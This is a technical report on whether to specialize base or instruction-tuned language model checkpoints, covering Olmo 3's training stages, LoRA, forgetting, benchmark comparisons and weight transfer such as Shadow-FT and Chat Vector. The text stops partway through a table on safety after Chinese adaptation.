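# Fine-tuning from base or instruction-tuned checkpoints for specialized deployments

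## What are the two starting points, and what does further training change?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model. A bank or hospital that wants a model for one job rarely trains its own from scratch. It downloads the weights of an open model, the billions of numbers set during training, and adjusts them by training on its own data. Many developers offer two versions of the weights. The base checkpoint comes straight from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The instruction-tuned checkpoint, also called the instruct or chat model, has then gone through post-training, in which the developer trains it to answer requests, decline some of them and keep to a conversational format.

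Either version can be trained further, which this report calls specialization. The choice between them matters because the deployer's data usually teach only the intended task. Any other behaviour the finished system needs, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting when it does not know something, has to come from the starting checkpoint or from extra work.

### One model, stage by stage

The training of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is easy to follow because Ai2 published the data and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, divide the base model's training into three stages. Pretraining uses as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific papers. Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a heavy share of mathematics,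 code and question answering. A long-context stage then raises the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and produces the base checkpoint.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. Ai2 uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage, which compares a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the preferred one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that score well, for instance because a program confirms that the number is right or the code passes its tests. The table shows these stages for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, with checkpoint names from the inventory in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026).

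| Stage | Training material | Public checkpoint at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, code and papers | Intermediate |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected and synthetic text | Intermediate |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from long papers | Olmo-3-1025-7B, the base |
| SFT | Prompts with good answers | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT |
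| Preference training | Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with rewards | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |

Ai2 also trained a Think variant, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an RL-Zero variant, which applies reinforcement learning to the base without SFT first. Few developers release this much. When Ai2 released another set of small models in November 2026, with checkpoints from throughout training, it noted that researchers often get only the final weights.

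Training the base takes much longer than post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the base and about 9 days for post-training, which includes repeated runs to find good settings. By that measure, an instruction-tuned checkpoint is mostly a base checkpoint with comparatively little training on top, though that added training accounts for most of what a user notices.

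### The same question to both

Suppose a customer writes, "My parcel shows as delivered but I never got it. What now?" A base checkpoint continues the text as some document might. It could add a second customer with the same complaint, because the message looks like a forum post. It could also give a sensible answer and then continue with a new question from an imaginary customer, since nothing in its training marks the end of a reply. An instruction-tuned checkpoint would more likely suggest asking the neighbours, request the order number and stop.

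A base checkpoint often answers properly when the prompt is better framed, for example with a few worked examples before the question, but framing is not always enough. In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained base models on traces of running programs but had to drop the tests with complex, structured instructions, because without instruction tuning the models produced nothing meaningful on them.

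What a model knows seems to change much less. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 94 tasks about American population statistics, such as how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. All the models did badly. Instruction tuning helped some, hurt others and made no large difference overall. The tasks cover one narrow kind of knowledge, and nobody had specialized the models first, but the result fits the common view that post-training mostly changes which of its possible outputs a model tends to produce.

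### What the deployer's own training does

Most specialization is SFT on the deployer's examples. Write x for a prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the desired answer. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this loss small, summed over all examples:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where its predictions differ most from the example. The sum usually covers only the answer, so the model learns to write replies but not customers' questions.

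The amount of data varies widely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used 200,000 conversations to teach its base models the general behaviour of an assistant, computing the loss only on the assistant's responses. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), which describes a system for a contest in educational question answering, used a loss of the same form to fit one of its two models to a single task with 1,055 items.

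Continued pretraining uses raw text, such as ten years of maintenance manuals, and computes the loss on every token without separating prompts from answers. This can teach the model vocabulary and facts that nobody has written questions about. Instruction tuning often follows because continued pretraining gives the model no practice in answering prompts.

A deployer must also decide how many weights may move. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, and it needs a lot of memory, because the usual optimizer stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with

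W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with r = 16, W contains 16,777,216 numbers. A and B contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. One of these two matrices starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the chosen checkpoint.

After training, the deployer can add AB to W and store the sum as ordinary weights. The CoTu team did this and released the results as standalone models. Because AB has the same shape as W, the deployer can also add it to the matching matrix of a sister checkpoint, which is the idea behind weight transfer.

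### Forgetting

Neither loss function contains a term for anything outside the training data. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an instruction-tuned checkpoint on 5,000 questions about accounts, each with a helpful answer. No example rewards the model for refusing to help with fraud or penalizes it for losing that habit. But the weights that produce refusals also contribute to the model's other behaviour, so training changes them too. Researchers use "forgetting" to mean the loss of an earlier ability or behaviour through later training.

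LoRA does not rule it out, because the method limits only the rank of the change, meaning the number of independent directions in which a matrix can move, not how far it can move in each. Mixing some of the old kind of data into the new is a more direct remedy. Ettinger and colleagues kept web pages and papers in the midtraining mix to avoid too large a shift from what the model had seen before.

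Other runs used unbalanced mixes of the full 100 billion tokens. One mix had extra mathematics, code and reasoning, and no question-answering or instruction data. The model trained on it scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 57.3 for the balanced mix, but 65.9 against 73.1 on generative question answering. The drop gives a rough idea of how much narrow data can lower scores on other tasks, and a deployer's data are usually far narrower. It isn't a clean measure of forgetting, because a lower score can mean either that an ability shrank or that it never grew.

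An instruction-tuned checkpoint already has the refusals, formats and expressions of doubt that its developer trained into it, and specialization may weaken them. A base checkpoint has few such behaviors to lose, but a deployer who starts there must add any that the system needs.

### What a base checkpoint now contains

This contrast was sharper a few years ago. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, defines a base model in the usual way, as one that has been through pretraining but no post-training. This definition doesn't specify what text the model was trained on, and that text has changed.

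Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of a base model trained on assistant-like text. According to the published breakdown of its midtraining mix, about 6% of the tokens are instruction data and about 8% are worked reasoning, most of it generated by other models. Together these come to about 14 billion tokens, more than fifty times as many as in the whole SFT stage of *Inoculation Midtraining*, which used 200,000 conversations, or about 260 million tokens. Olmo 3's long-context stage then draws two thirds of its tokens from the same midtraining mix.

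Ettinger and colleagues included instruction and reasoning data because it improved the base model's test results. In a trial with the total number of tokens held constant, the mix with this data beat the mix without it on every group of base-model tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and mathematics from 43.1 to 48.7. They left out the chat template's special markers, which show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Models trained on those markers kept outputting them, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to zero because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The finished base model has therefore seen many dialogues, but without the chat template that an instruct model receives them in.

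Other models were trained in much the same way. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a specialized late-stage data mix for Ai2's previous generation, and Olmo 3 took its subset of Flan, a large instruction collection, from that mix. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding reasoning and agent data in the last 0.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and search, the developers converted instruction collections into raw pretraining text and rewrote some single questions as multi-turn discussions.

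Much of this survives as usable behaviour, at least in mathematics. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base and fixed the first token of its response as a full stop with two line breaks and the second as "Okay". They changed no weights and gave no examples. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The RL-Zero version, which Ai2 had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, reached 75%. When they ran reinforcement learning themselves, the next-token probabilities changed most at the first two positions, and the probability of the helpful opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65.

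The cue works because "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining mix. Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller mix of 10 billion tokens and trained again. Forcing the resulting model to open with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%.

In that experiment, the probability that the model began with "Okay" by itself dropped from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million after the replacement. Yet when the researchers supplied the word, the reasoning came back and accuracy reached 38.3%. A behaviour can therefore disappear from a model's ordinary output and still be there in the weights. If a behaviour is missing when a model is tested after specialization, the model may have stopped producing it by default without having forgotten how.

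None of this turns a base checkpoint into an instruct model. The comparison was with RL-Zero on mathematics and code, and without the cue the base model still got most of the MATH-500 problems wrong. But how much the two starting points differ depends on when and how the model was trained. An experiment on a base checkpoint from 2023 probably tested a model closer to one trained only on raw web text than the same experiment would today, so its result may not carry over to newer models.

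Deployers often cannot inspect the data a checkpoint was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits pretraining disclosure for 41 models and classes 27 of them as open in weights only. Even an unusually open release can be incomplete. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, published its base model Prelude 9B on December 2, 2026 with weights, logs and the data from the main training phase, but had yet to release the data from the final phase, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). The missing data may be the most important, because the Olmo and Solar teams put their reasoning data in the late phases.

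### When there is no base to download

Some models have no base checkpoint available, so developers cannot choose between starting points. Microsoft released Phi-4 without one, and Plečko and colleagues, citing the Phi-4 report, give safety concerns as the reason. The *gpt-oss model card* and *Introducing gpt-oss* describe OpenAI's two open-weight models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, as post-trained. The announcement likens the post-training process to the one used for o4-mini. OpenAI lists no base model alongside them.

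Alibaba releases base models for only some sizes of its Qwen family. Wang and colleagues ran their experiment on the base of Qwen3-14B, but Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base. The Qwen3.5 models range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, write that "some of them even" come with base models, which suggests that people now have little expectation of getting one. For the newer Qwen3.8, Qwen lists two open models, with 2.4 trillion and 27 billion parameters. The card for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, a compressed copy of the smaller model, describes its weights as those of the post-trained model. A deployer who wants a base model has to check whether one is available at the exact size.

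### Four routes

Where both checkpoints exist, a deployer has several options. The simplest are to tune the base on the task data and use the result as is, or to tune the instruction-tuned checkpoint on the same data and hope that little of the developer's post-training is lost. A deployer can also tune the base and then add the learned change in weights to the instruction-tuned checkpoint. This takes almost no extra compute, but it works only if the two sets of weights are still close enough.

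The last option is to tune the base and then redo post-training. Outside teams can post-train another developer's base. Hugging Face built Zephyr on the Mistral 7B base, and Ai2 built Tülu 3 on the Llama 3.1 base, both with SFT followed by preference training. Matching the original developer's results is harder. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) cites work in which roughly ten thousand carefully prepared examples were enough for everyday dialogue, but adds that models made this way still fall short of the official instruct versions, especially on demanding tasks.

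## Which starting point learns a task better from labelled examples?

A simple way to compare the two starting points is to give the base and instruct models the same training and test them in the same way, so that only the starting weights differ. Researchers seldom do this. Much of the evidence comes from studies that compare the two checkpoints without fine-tuning either, or that fine-tune only one.

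### Scores before any tuning

A deployer could test both checkpoints as released and tune the better one, but two versions of the same model are harder to compare this way than models from different families, because their untuned scores depend so much on how the tester prompts them. Across families, the method seems to work reasonably well. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes tuning Mistral, OLMo and Phi models on questions about tables, and the model that scored highest before tuning usually scored highest afterwards. On one test set, TATQA, Mistral started at 18.0, against 14.3 and 13.0 for the others, and also scored highest after tuning.

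Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, tested six pairs of base and chat models on academic text from four fields, including economics and artificial intelligence. They cut each sentence off just before a technical term and recorded how highly the model ranked that term among possible next tokens. The base models generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 did worse in all four fields after instruction tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B declined less and occasionally improved. The test closely resembles pretraining. This is fair in one sense, because both versions were pretrained, but the chat version has since learned to write a different kind of text.

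Polish exams give the opposite result. In *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) collected almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from national school and vocational exams and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The instruct version scored higher than the base version in eight of nine pairs. Most of the differences were small, from a loss of 1.77 points for Mistral 7B v0.1 to a gain of 3.45 for Llama 3 8B.

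The format of the test may explain much of the disagreement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports both patterns within the Qwen3 family. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the instruct versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that required some mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since the first task resembles pretraining text and mathematics is a focus of instruction tuning.

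Results are mixed for larger models too. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to a trillion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base beat its instruct version by about 33 points. With eight examples, the gap was 4 points. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the same base scored 51.7 and its instruct version 44.9, but the instruct versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat their bases.

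These leads are hard to interpret because the two versions made their 20 attempts differently. Munjal and colleagues made the base models begin each attempt with a different likely first token, but sampled the instruct models in the ordinary way. Since a forced opening alone nearly doubled the Olmo 3 base's score on MATH-500, the decoding method could account for much of the difference. The size of the lead also depends on the grading program. On MATH-500, the Qwen3-14B base led the instruct model by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another.

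Instruction tuning also changes some skills more than others. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) tracks a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding base model through two rounds of instruction tuning, on 75,000 and then 110,000 examples. The model's scores on different coding tests rose and fell repeatedly during training. For learning from examples in the prompt, the best point may lie between the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) reports that scaling down the weight change from instruction tuning produced models that beat both by a few percent.

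### Losing knowledge and failing to elicit it

A model that fails a question it used to answer may have lost the fact. Or it may still have what it needs but, like the Olmo 3 base without its "Okay", fail to produce it for that prompt or produce it in a form the grading program can't read. The second problem is an elicitation failure, which a better prompt or a few examples can often fix.

Average accuracy hides much of this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. They count the share of questions that were right before training and wrong after it, F, and the share that went the other way. Some flips are only luck, so they subtract the number expected from guessing. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know, then for every k − 1 wrong guesses there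 is one lucky hit. With accuracy a before training and b after it, the expected share of lucky hits that turn into errors is

F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after tuning, but 12% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Of the 12% that went from right to wrong, the formula attributes 3 percentage points (0.3/3 × 0.3) to luck, which leaves 9% of all questions as real losses.

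Harmon and colleagues point out that a real loss in this sense can still be a failure of elicitation. After continued pretraining on code, a model they asked a plain question about the US president might answer and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. This looked like heavy forgetting under the chat-style prompt, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included a few examples of the expected format.

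They also compared general-purpose base models with their instruct versions. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. They suspect the gains come more from making existing knowledge easier to elicit than from adding new knowledge. A base model that scores lower than its instruct version on a plain prompt may therefore contain just as much knowledge, and a few hundred labelled examples that teach the answer format could be enough to bring its score level.

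### Tuning an instruct model on 2,000 examples

The best-known evidence against tuning instruct models directly comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*. They trained instruct models from five developers for one pass on 2,000 examples from a general instruction collection, chosen for high quality scores and spread evenly over its categories. They trained each model separately with full fine-tuning and with rank-128 LoRA, then tested the results on 19 benchmarks (seven in mathematics, three in code and nine in knowledge and reasoning). Their alternative, also called Shadow-FT, tunes the base model on the same examples and transfers the resulting weight changes to the instruct model.

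The table gives the average over the three groups of benchmarks, with full and LoRA results pooled, ordered from largest loss to largest gain.

| Instruct model | As released | After direct tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 44.6 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 43.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.1 | 60.1 |
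| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Yi 6B | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Falcon3 3B | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.0 | 60.1 |

Five models lost more than a point, four gained more than a point and four barely changed. Wu and colleagues say direct tuning brings marginal gains or degeneration, which fits the Qwen3 results well but the Falcon3 results poorly.

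The most striking result is for Qwen3-4B on code, where LoRA lowered the average from 66.4 to 59.6. Most of the drop comes from one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which fell from 50.1 to 33.3. The two versions of HumanEval, where the model writes short functions, fell by only about 2 points each. The worst part of LiveCodeBench was the code-execution test, which fell from 41.8 to 13.1. With full fine-tuning on the same data, that score was 43.1 and the code average did not change.

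The execution test also gave an odd result for Llama 3.2 3B, which scored exactly zero as released and 9.7 after LoRA on the 2,000 general examples. The examples probably changed how the model wrote its answers rather than teaching it to trace programs. If so, a change in how Qwen3-4B wrote its answers could also explain part of its drop, but confirming this would require reading the outputs.

General examples and benchmarks also differ somewhat from a deployer's work, so the runs on domain data matter more. Wu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models on 2,000 coding examples and, separately, on two sets of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Scores fell even in the domain of the training data. After training on code, Qwen3-8B's code score fell from 72.7 to 67.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 50.9 to 41.5. After training on one of the mathematics sets, their mathematics scores fell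 by 2.4 and 2.2 points respectively.

Direct LoRA worked much better on chart questions. Training on 10,000 examples raised Gemma 3 12B from 37.4 to 53.5 on a benchmark of the same kind, and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model from 22.1 to 74.4. An instruct model can therefore learn from labelled examples when it does the task badly to begin with and the training data resemble the test. Scores fell on mathematics and code, where the model's developer had already trained it heavily and a couple of thousand outside examples had little to add.

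### Training both starts on the same data

None of these results shows how a tuned base model would have done. Wu and colleagues compare the two starting points once, in an appendix. They tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B with the same settings on 1,000 medical questions with worked reasoning, then gave both models five medical tests.

| Test | Instruct | Tuned instruct | Base | Tuned base |
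|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, medical part | 23.9 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 25.2 | 24.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| MedMCQA | 30.2 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 30.6 |
| MedQA | 26.0 | 25.6 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| PubMedQA | 55.9 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| Average | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Training raised the base model's score by about half a point and lowered the instruct model's by almost a point, but the tuned instruct model still scored higher on average than the tuned base model. The untuned instruct model beat both, so in this experiment a deployer would have done better not to tune either checkpoint directly.

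The instruct model's lead in the average comes mostly from MMLU-Pro, though, where the base scored about half as much both before and after training. The tuned base won three of the five tests. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so 13% isn't far above guessing, and 25% on GPQA, which has four options, is about what guessing would score. A model this small has little medical knowledge from either starting point, and differences of a point or two between such scores are weak evidence about larger models.

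The fullest comparison of the two starting points is in an older paper, *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (Nayak, Nan and colleagues, 2024). It introduces Bonito, a model that turns unlabelled text into questions with answers. The researchers used Bonito to make training sets from seven collections, including contracts, privacy policies, medical abstracts and newspaper articles. The tasks were two forms of classification (answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether a statement follows from a passage) and extraction, in which the model copies the answer out of the text. The researchers trained every starting checkpoint on the same generated examples and in nearly the same way, using a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the seven test sets.

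| Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 27.6 | 66.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36.1 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned by Nayak and colleagues | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 23.4 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned by Nayak and colleagues | 42.4 | 63.1 |

Nayak and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned variants end up higher than the bases, but this holds only for the variants they tuned themselves on P3, a public collection of language tasks. Mistral's own instruct model, the kind of checkpoint a deployer would download, started 8.5 points above the base and finished level with it. P3 also supplied Bonito's training material, so their variants had already been trained on tasks much like the ones that followed. The advantage may come from that earlier training on similar tasks more than from instruction tuning in general.

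In extraction, labelled examples can quickly fix an elicitation problem. On newspaper articles, the Mistral instruct model scored 19.7 before training, below the base model's 24.1, because it tended to reply in chatty sentences when the test required a short span of text. After training, the two scored 80.1 and 80.0. The gaps were larger in classification, where the tuned base model led by 5.4 points on the medical abstracts, while the tuned instruct model led by 3.7 on privacy policies and by 0.9 on checking claims against evidence.

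In another run, Nayak and colleagues trained both Mistral checkpoints on existing datasets of the same task types instead of generated examples. This time the official instruct model scored higher, 70.0 to 67.5, and again most of the difference came from the medical abstracts. When they added examples generated from the target collections, the gap narrowed to between 0.5 and 1.6 points, depending on the version of Bonito used. The starting point seems to matter less as the training data become more similar to the target task.

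Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on current models, so the evidence on classification and extraction comes from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. *Intern-S1* (2025), a paper on a scientific model that handles text and images, does report a comparison of both starting points on a small model, run before the large one was trained. It reports similar results in one case, better results from the instruct model in another, and a slight preference for instruct overall. It adds that instruct models tend to give a narrower range of outputs, which matters if reinforcement learning comes next.

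### Does an instruct model need fewer examples?

Many deployers have only a few hundred labelled examples. With so few, an instruction-tuned checkpoint plausibly has an advantage, because it already treats a prompt as a request and doesn't have to learn this from the examples.

The usual evidence is *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (Gupta, Sawant and colleagues, 2023). It compared T5-3B, an older Google model with 3 billion parameters, with Tk-Instruct, the same model after instruction tuning on 757 tasks. The researchers trained both on 119 other tasks with about 375,000 examples in total, and scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a model reproduces in the same order. T5-3B scored 70.99 when trained on all the data. Tk-Instruct scored 70.40 with up to 200 examples per task, about 6% of the data, and 74.68 with all of it.

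Tk-Instruct received a definition of the task and two worked examples with every input, in both training and testing. T5 received only the input, which was about a quarter as long on average, and had to infer the task from the training pairs. The longer prompt must account for some of the apparent reduction in the data needed. Gupta and colleagues also trained a T5 model on the same 757 tasks without instructions. With 200 examples per task, it scored 64.29, below the 65.93 that Tk-Instruct reached with 100, but this model also received no definition or worked examples.

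So the finding supports the modest claim that a model trained on many tasks with descriptions needs fewer examples of a new task when the prompt describes it. The saving is probably smaller today, because a current base model such as Olmo 3 has already trained on instruction data, which T5 had not.

### Why tuning might lower an instruct model's scores

Wu and colleagues attribute the falls to a conflict between the new examples and the instruction-following behaviour already in the weights. Their evidence is training curves for Qwen3-8B with LoRA. At the first step, the instruct model's loss on the examples was 22.6% higher than the base's, and its gradient, which sets the size and direction of the weight update, was 3.25 times as large. The instruct model's gradient then fell sharply within about 11 of the 61 steps, while the base's shrank more gradually, by 58%. By the end, the gradients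 were about equal, but the instruct model's loss was still 2.4% higher.

The curves show that the instruct model began further from the example answers, but not that it was harder to train. A model with a strong style assigns low probability to other wordings of a correct answer, and the loss counts every word. We would also expect a large first gradient followed by a quick drop if the model had to change its style and did so quickly.

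A simpler explanation is that the example answers were worse than those the model could already give. Qwen3 went through extensive post-training on mathematics and code, so imitating 2,000 outside answers could easily make it worse. Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 6B, which started with much lower scores, gained from the same answers. Falcon3 10B fits less well, since it started fairly high and gained the most. The same answers did help Qwen3 when Wu and colleagues trained the base model on them and transferred the resulting weight change to the instruct model. This could still fit the explanation, because the answers may have been better than the weaker base's own, and training on them may therefore have changed the weights differently. A direct test, which Wu and colleagues did not run, would be to train the instruct model on its own correct answers to the 2,000 prompts.

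The learning rate, which scales each update, may also have contributed to the damage. The settings for Qwen3 and Llama came from a search, but the same settings were reused for Gemma, Yi and Falcon. Gemma 3 4B then fell from 54.0 to 35.3 in mathematics under full fine-tuning, but only to 49.1 under LoRA. With Qwen3-4B, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning. Because the more harmful method differs between models, poorly suited settings are probably at least part of the cause.

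The rank of the LoRA update also mattered. Wu and colleagues varied it from 4 to 512 on Llama 3.2 1B, trying four learning rates at each rank and keeping the best result. Larger ranks made direct tuning worse, so a poorly chosen learning rate can't fully explain the decline. This suggests trying a much smaller rank before giving up on an instruct model that declined at rank 128. The lowest learning rate they tried was 0.00005, and a lower one might have done less harm.

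Training made only one pass over the data, so too many passes cannot explain these falls. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in Qwen instruct models of 7 to 32 billion parameters after a few passes over small sets of reasoning examples. They also found little gain outside the training domain. One of the training sets was LIMO, which Wu and colleagues also used. The models Harmon and colleagues examined were mostly larger and their tests were multiple-choice, so both results can be true, but training on a small dataset evidently does not always cause damage.

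Errors in answer format at test time can also look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw high apparent forgetting among instruct models tuned on large sets of coding problems, but when they read the outputs, they found much simpler faults. Asked for the letter of an option, a model would give the number printed next to it or put its answer inside Python code. A deployer whose tuned model scores worse than the original should read fifty of its answers before concluding that it has forgotten anything.

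Format is unlikely to explain the whole performance gap in Shadow-FT. With thinking mode on, the directly tuned Qwen3-8B stayed more than 30% behind the original model no matter how many attempts it got per problem. If tuning had only made the model less consistent, extra attempts should have narrowed the gap.

### When a longer-trained base is harder to tune

The base may have a weakness too, depending on how long its developer pretrained it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where more pretraining made the base a worse starting point, an effect they called catastrophic overtraining.

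Researchers took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model, from different points in its pretraining and tuned each on the same assistant conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard reasoning and knowledge tests. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

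To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained very small models (15 to 90 million parameters) and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its predictions of ordinary text. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, so a longer-trained model is still better after the noise is added. Past some point, the sensitivity grows faster and a longer-trained model is worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, with the turning point coming earlier at higher rates. At high enough rates, the models also got worse at the task they were learning, including simple classification.

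It isn't clear how many current models this affects. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, so it would fall short of that point if the ratio is what matters, but nobody has shown that it is. The effect also gives no reason to prefer the instruct model, which has had the same pretraining as the base model plus further training.

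## Can a change learned on the base be moved to the instruction-tuned model?

Weight transfer takes the change that the base learned from the task data and applies it to the instruct model, which never trains on that data. This is meant to add the new skill without damaging the developer's post-training.

### The arithmetic

Write W_B for the weights of the base, W_I for the matching weights of the instruct model and W_B⁺ for the base after tuning. The new instruct weights are

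W_I⁺ = W_I + (W_B⁺ − W_B)

The same terms in another order give

W_I⁺ = W_B⁺ + (W_I − W_B)

The second form starts from the tuned base and adds the difference that post-training made. This produces the same weights as adding the task difference to the instruct model. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.52 in the instruct model and 0.47 in the tuned base, then tuning changed it by −0.03 and post-training changed it by +0.02. Adding the tuning change to the instruct model gives 0.52 − 0.03 = 0.49, and adding the post-training change to the tuned base gives 0.47 + 0.02 = 0.49.

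The sum only approximates the model the developer would get by post-training the tuned base. It includes post-training as a fixed change, whereas actual post-training would start from different weights and take a different path.

Wu and colleagues justify the approximation by how close the two checkpoints are. They measure a relative gap,

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

which is 0 for identical weights and close to 1 when one set is much larger than the other. For the single weight above it is 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02. The average for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.016. Every pair they measured came out below 0.05, and larger models had smaller gaps. Because the denominator counts both sets of weights, 0.016 means that the average difference is about 3% of the average weight's size.

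Closeness matters because a model's output responds almost in proportion to a small enough change in its weights. The effects of two such changes therefore roughly add up, apart from a term that depends on both changes together. Transfer works when that term is small, but σ doesn't measure it. The gap of 0.016 accounts for the whole difference between a model that rambles and one that answers, so small changes can have large effects. Two small changes can also interfere if they alter the same parts of the computation.

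### Task vectors, Chat Vector and RE-Adapt

The idea comes from Ilharco and colleagues' work on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the skill learned in fine-tuning, subtracting it can remove a behaviour, and adding several vectors can combine skills. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) point out in *RE-Adapt* that the vectors in that work were almost at right angles to each other, which kept them from interfering. They don't assume this is true of post-training, which covers many tasks at once.

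Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used the second form of the sum to adapt Llama 2 to a new language. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter base on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly Traditional Chinese, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2 Chat and its base. For comparison, they fine-tuned models from both checkpoints on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers. GPT-4 scored each reply to 80 questions out of a possible 10 points, and GPT-3.5 classified replies to 200 prompts in each of several risky categories as safe or unsafe.

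| Model, after Chinese pretraining | Score | Unsafe replies, insults | Unsafe replies, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat model, fine-tuned | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |
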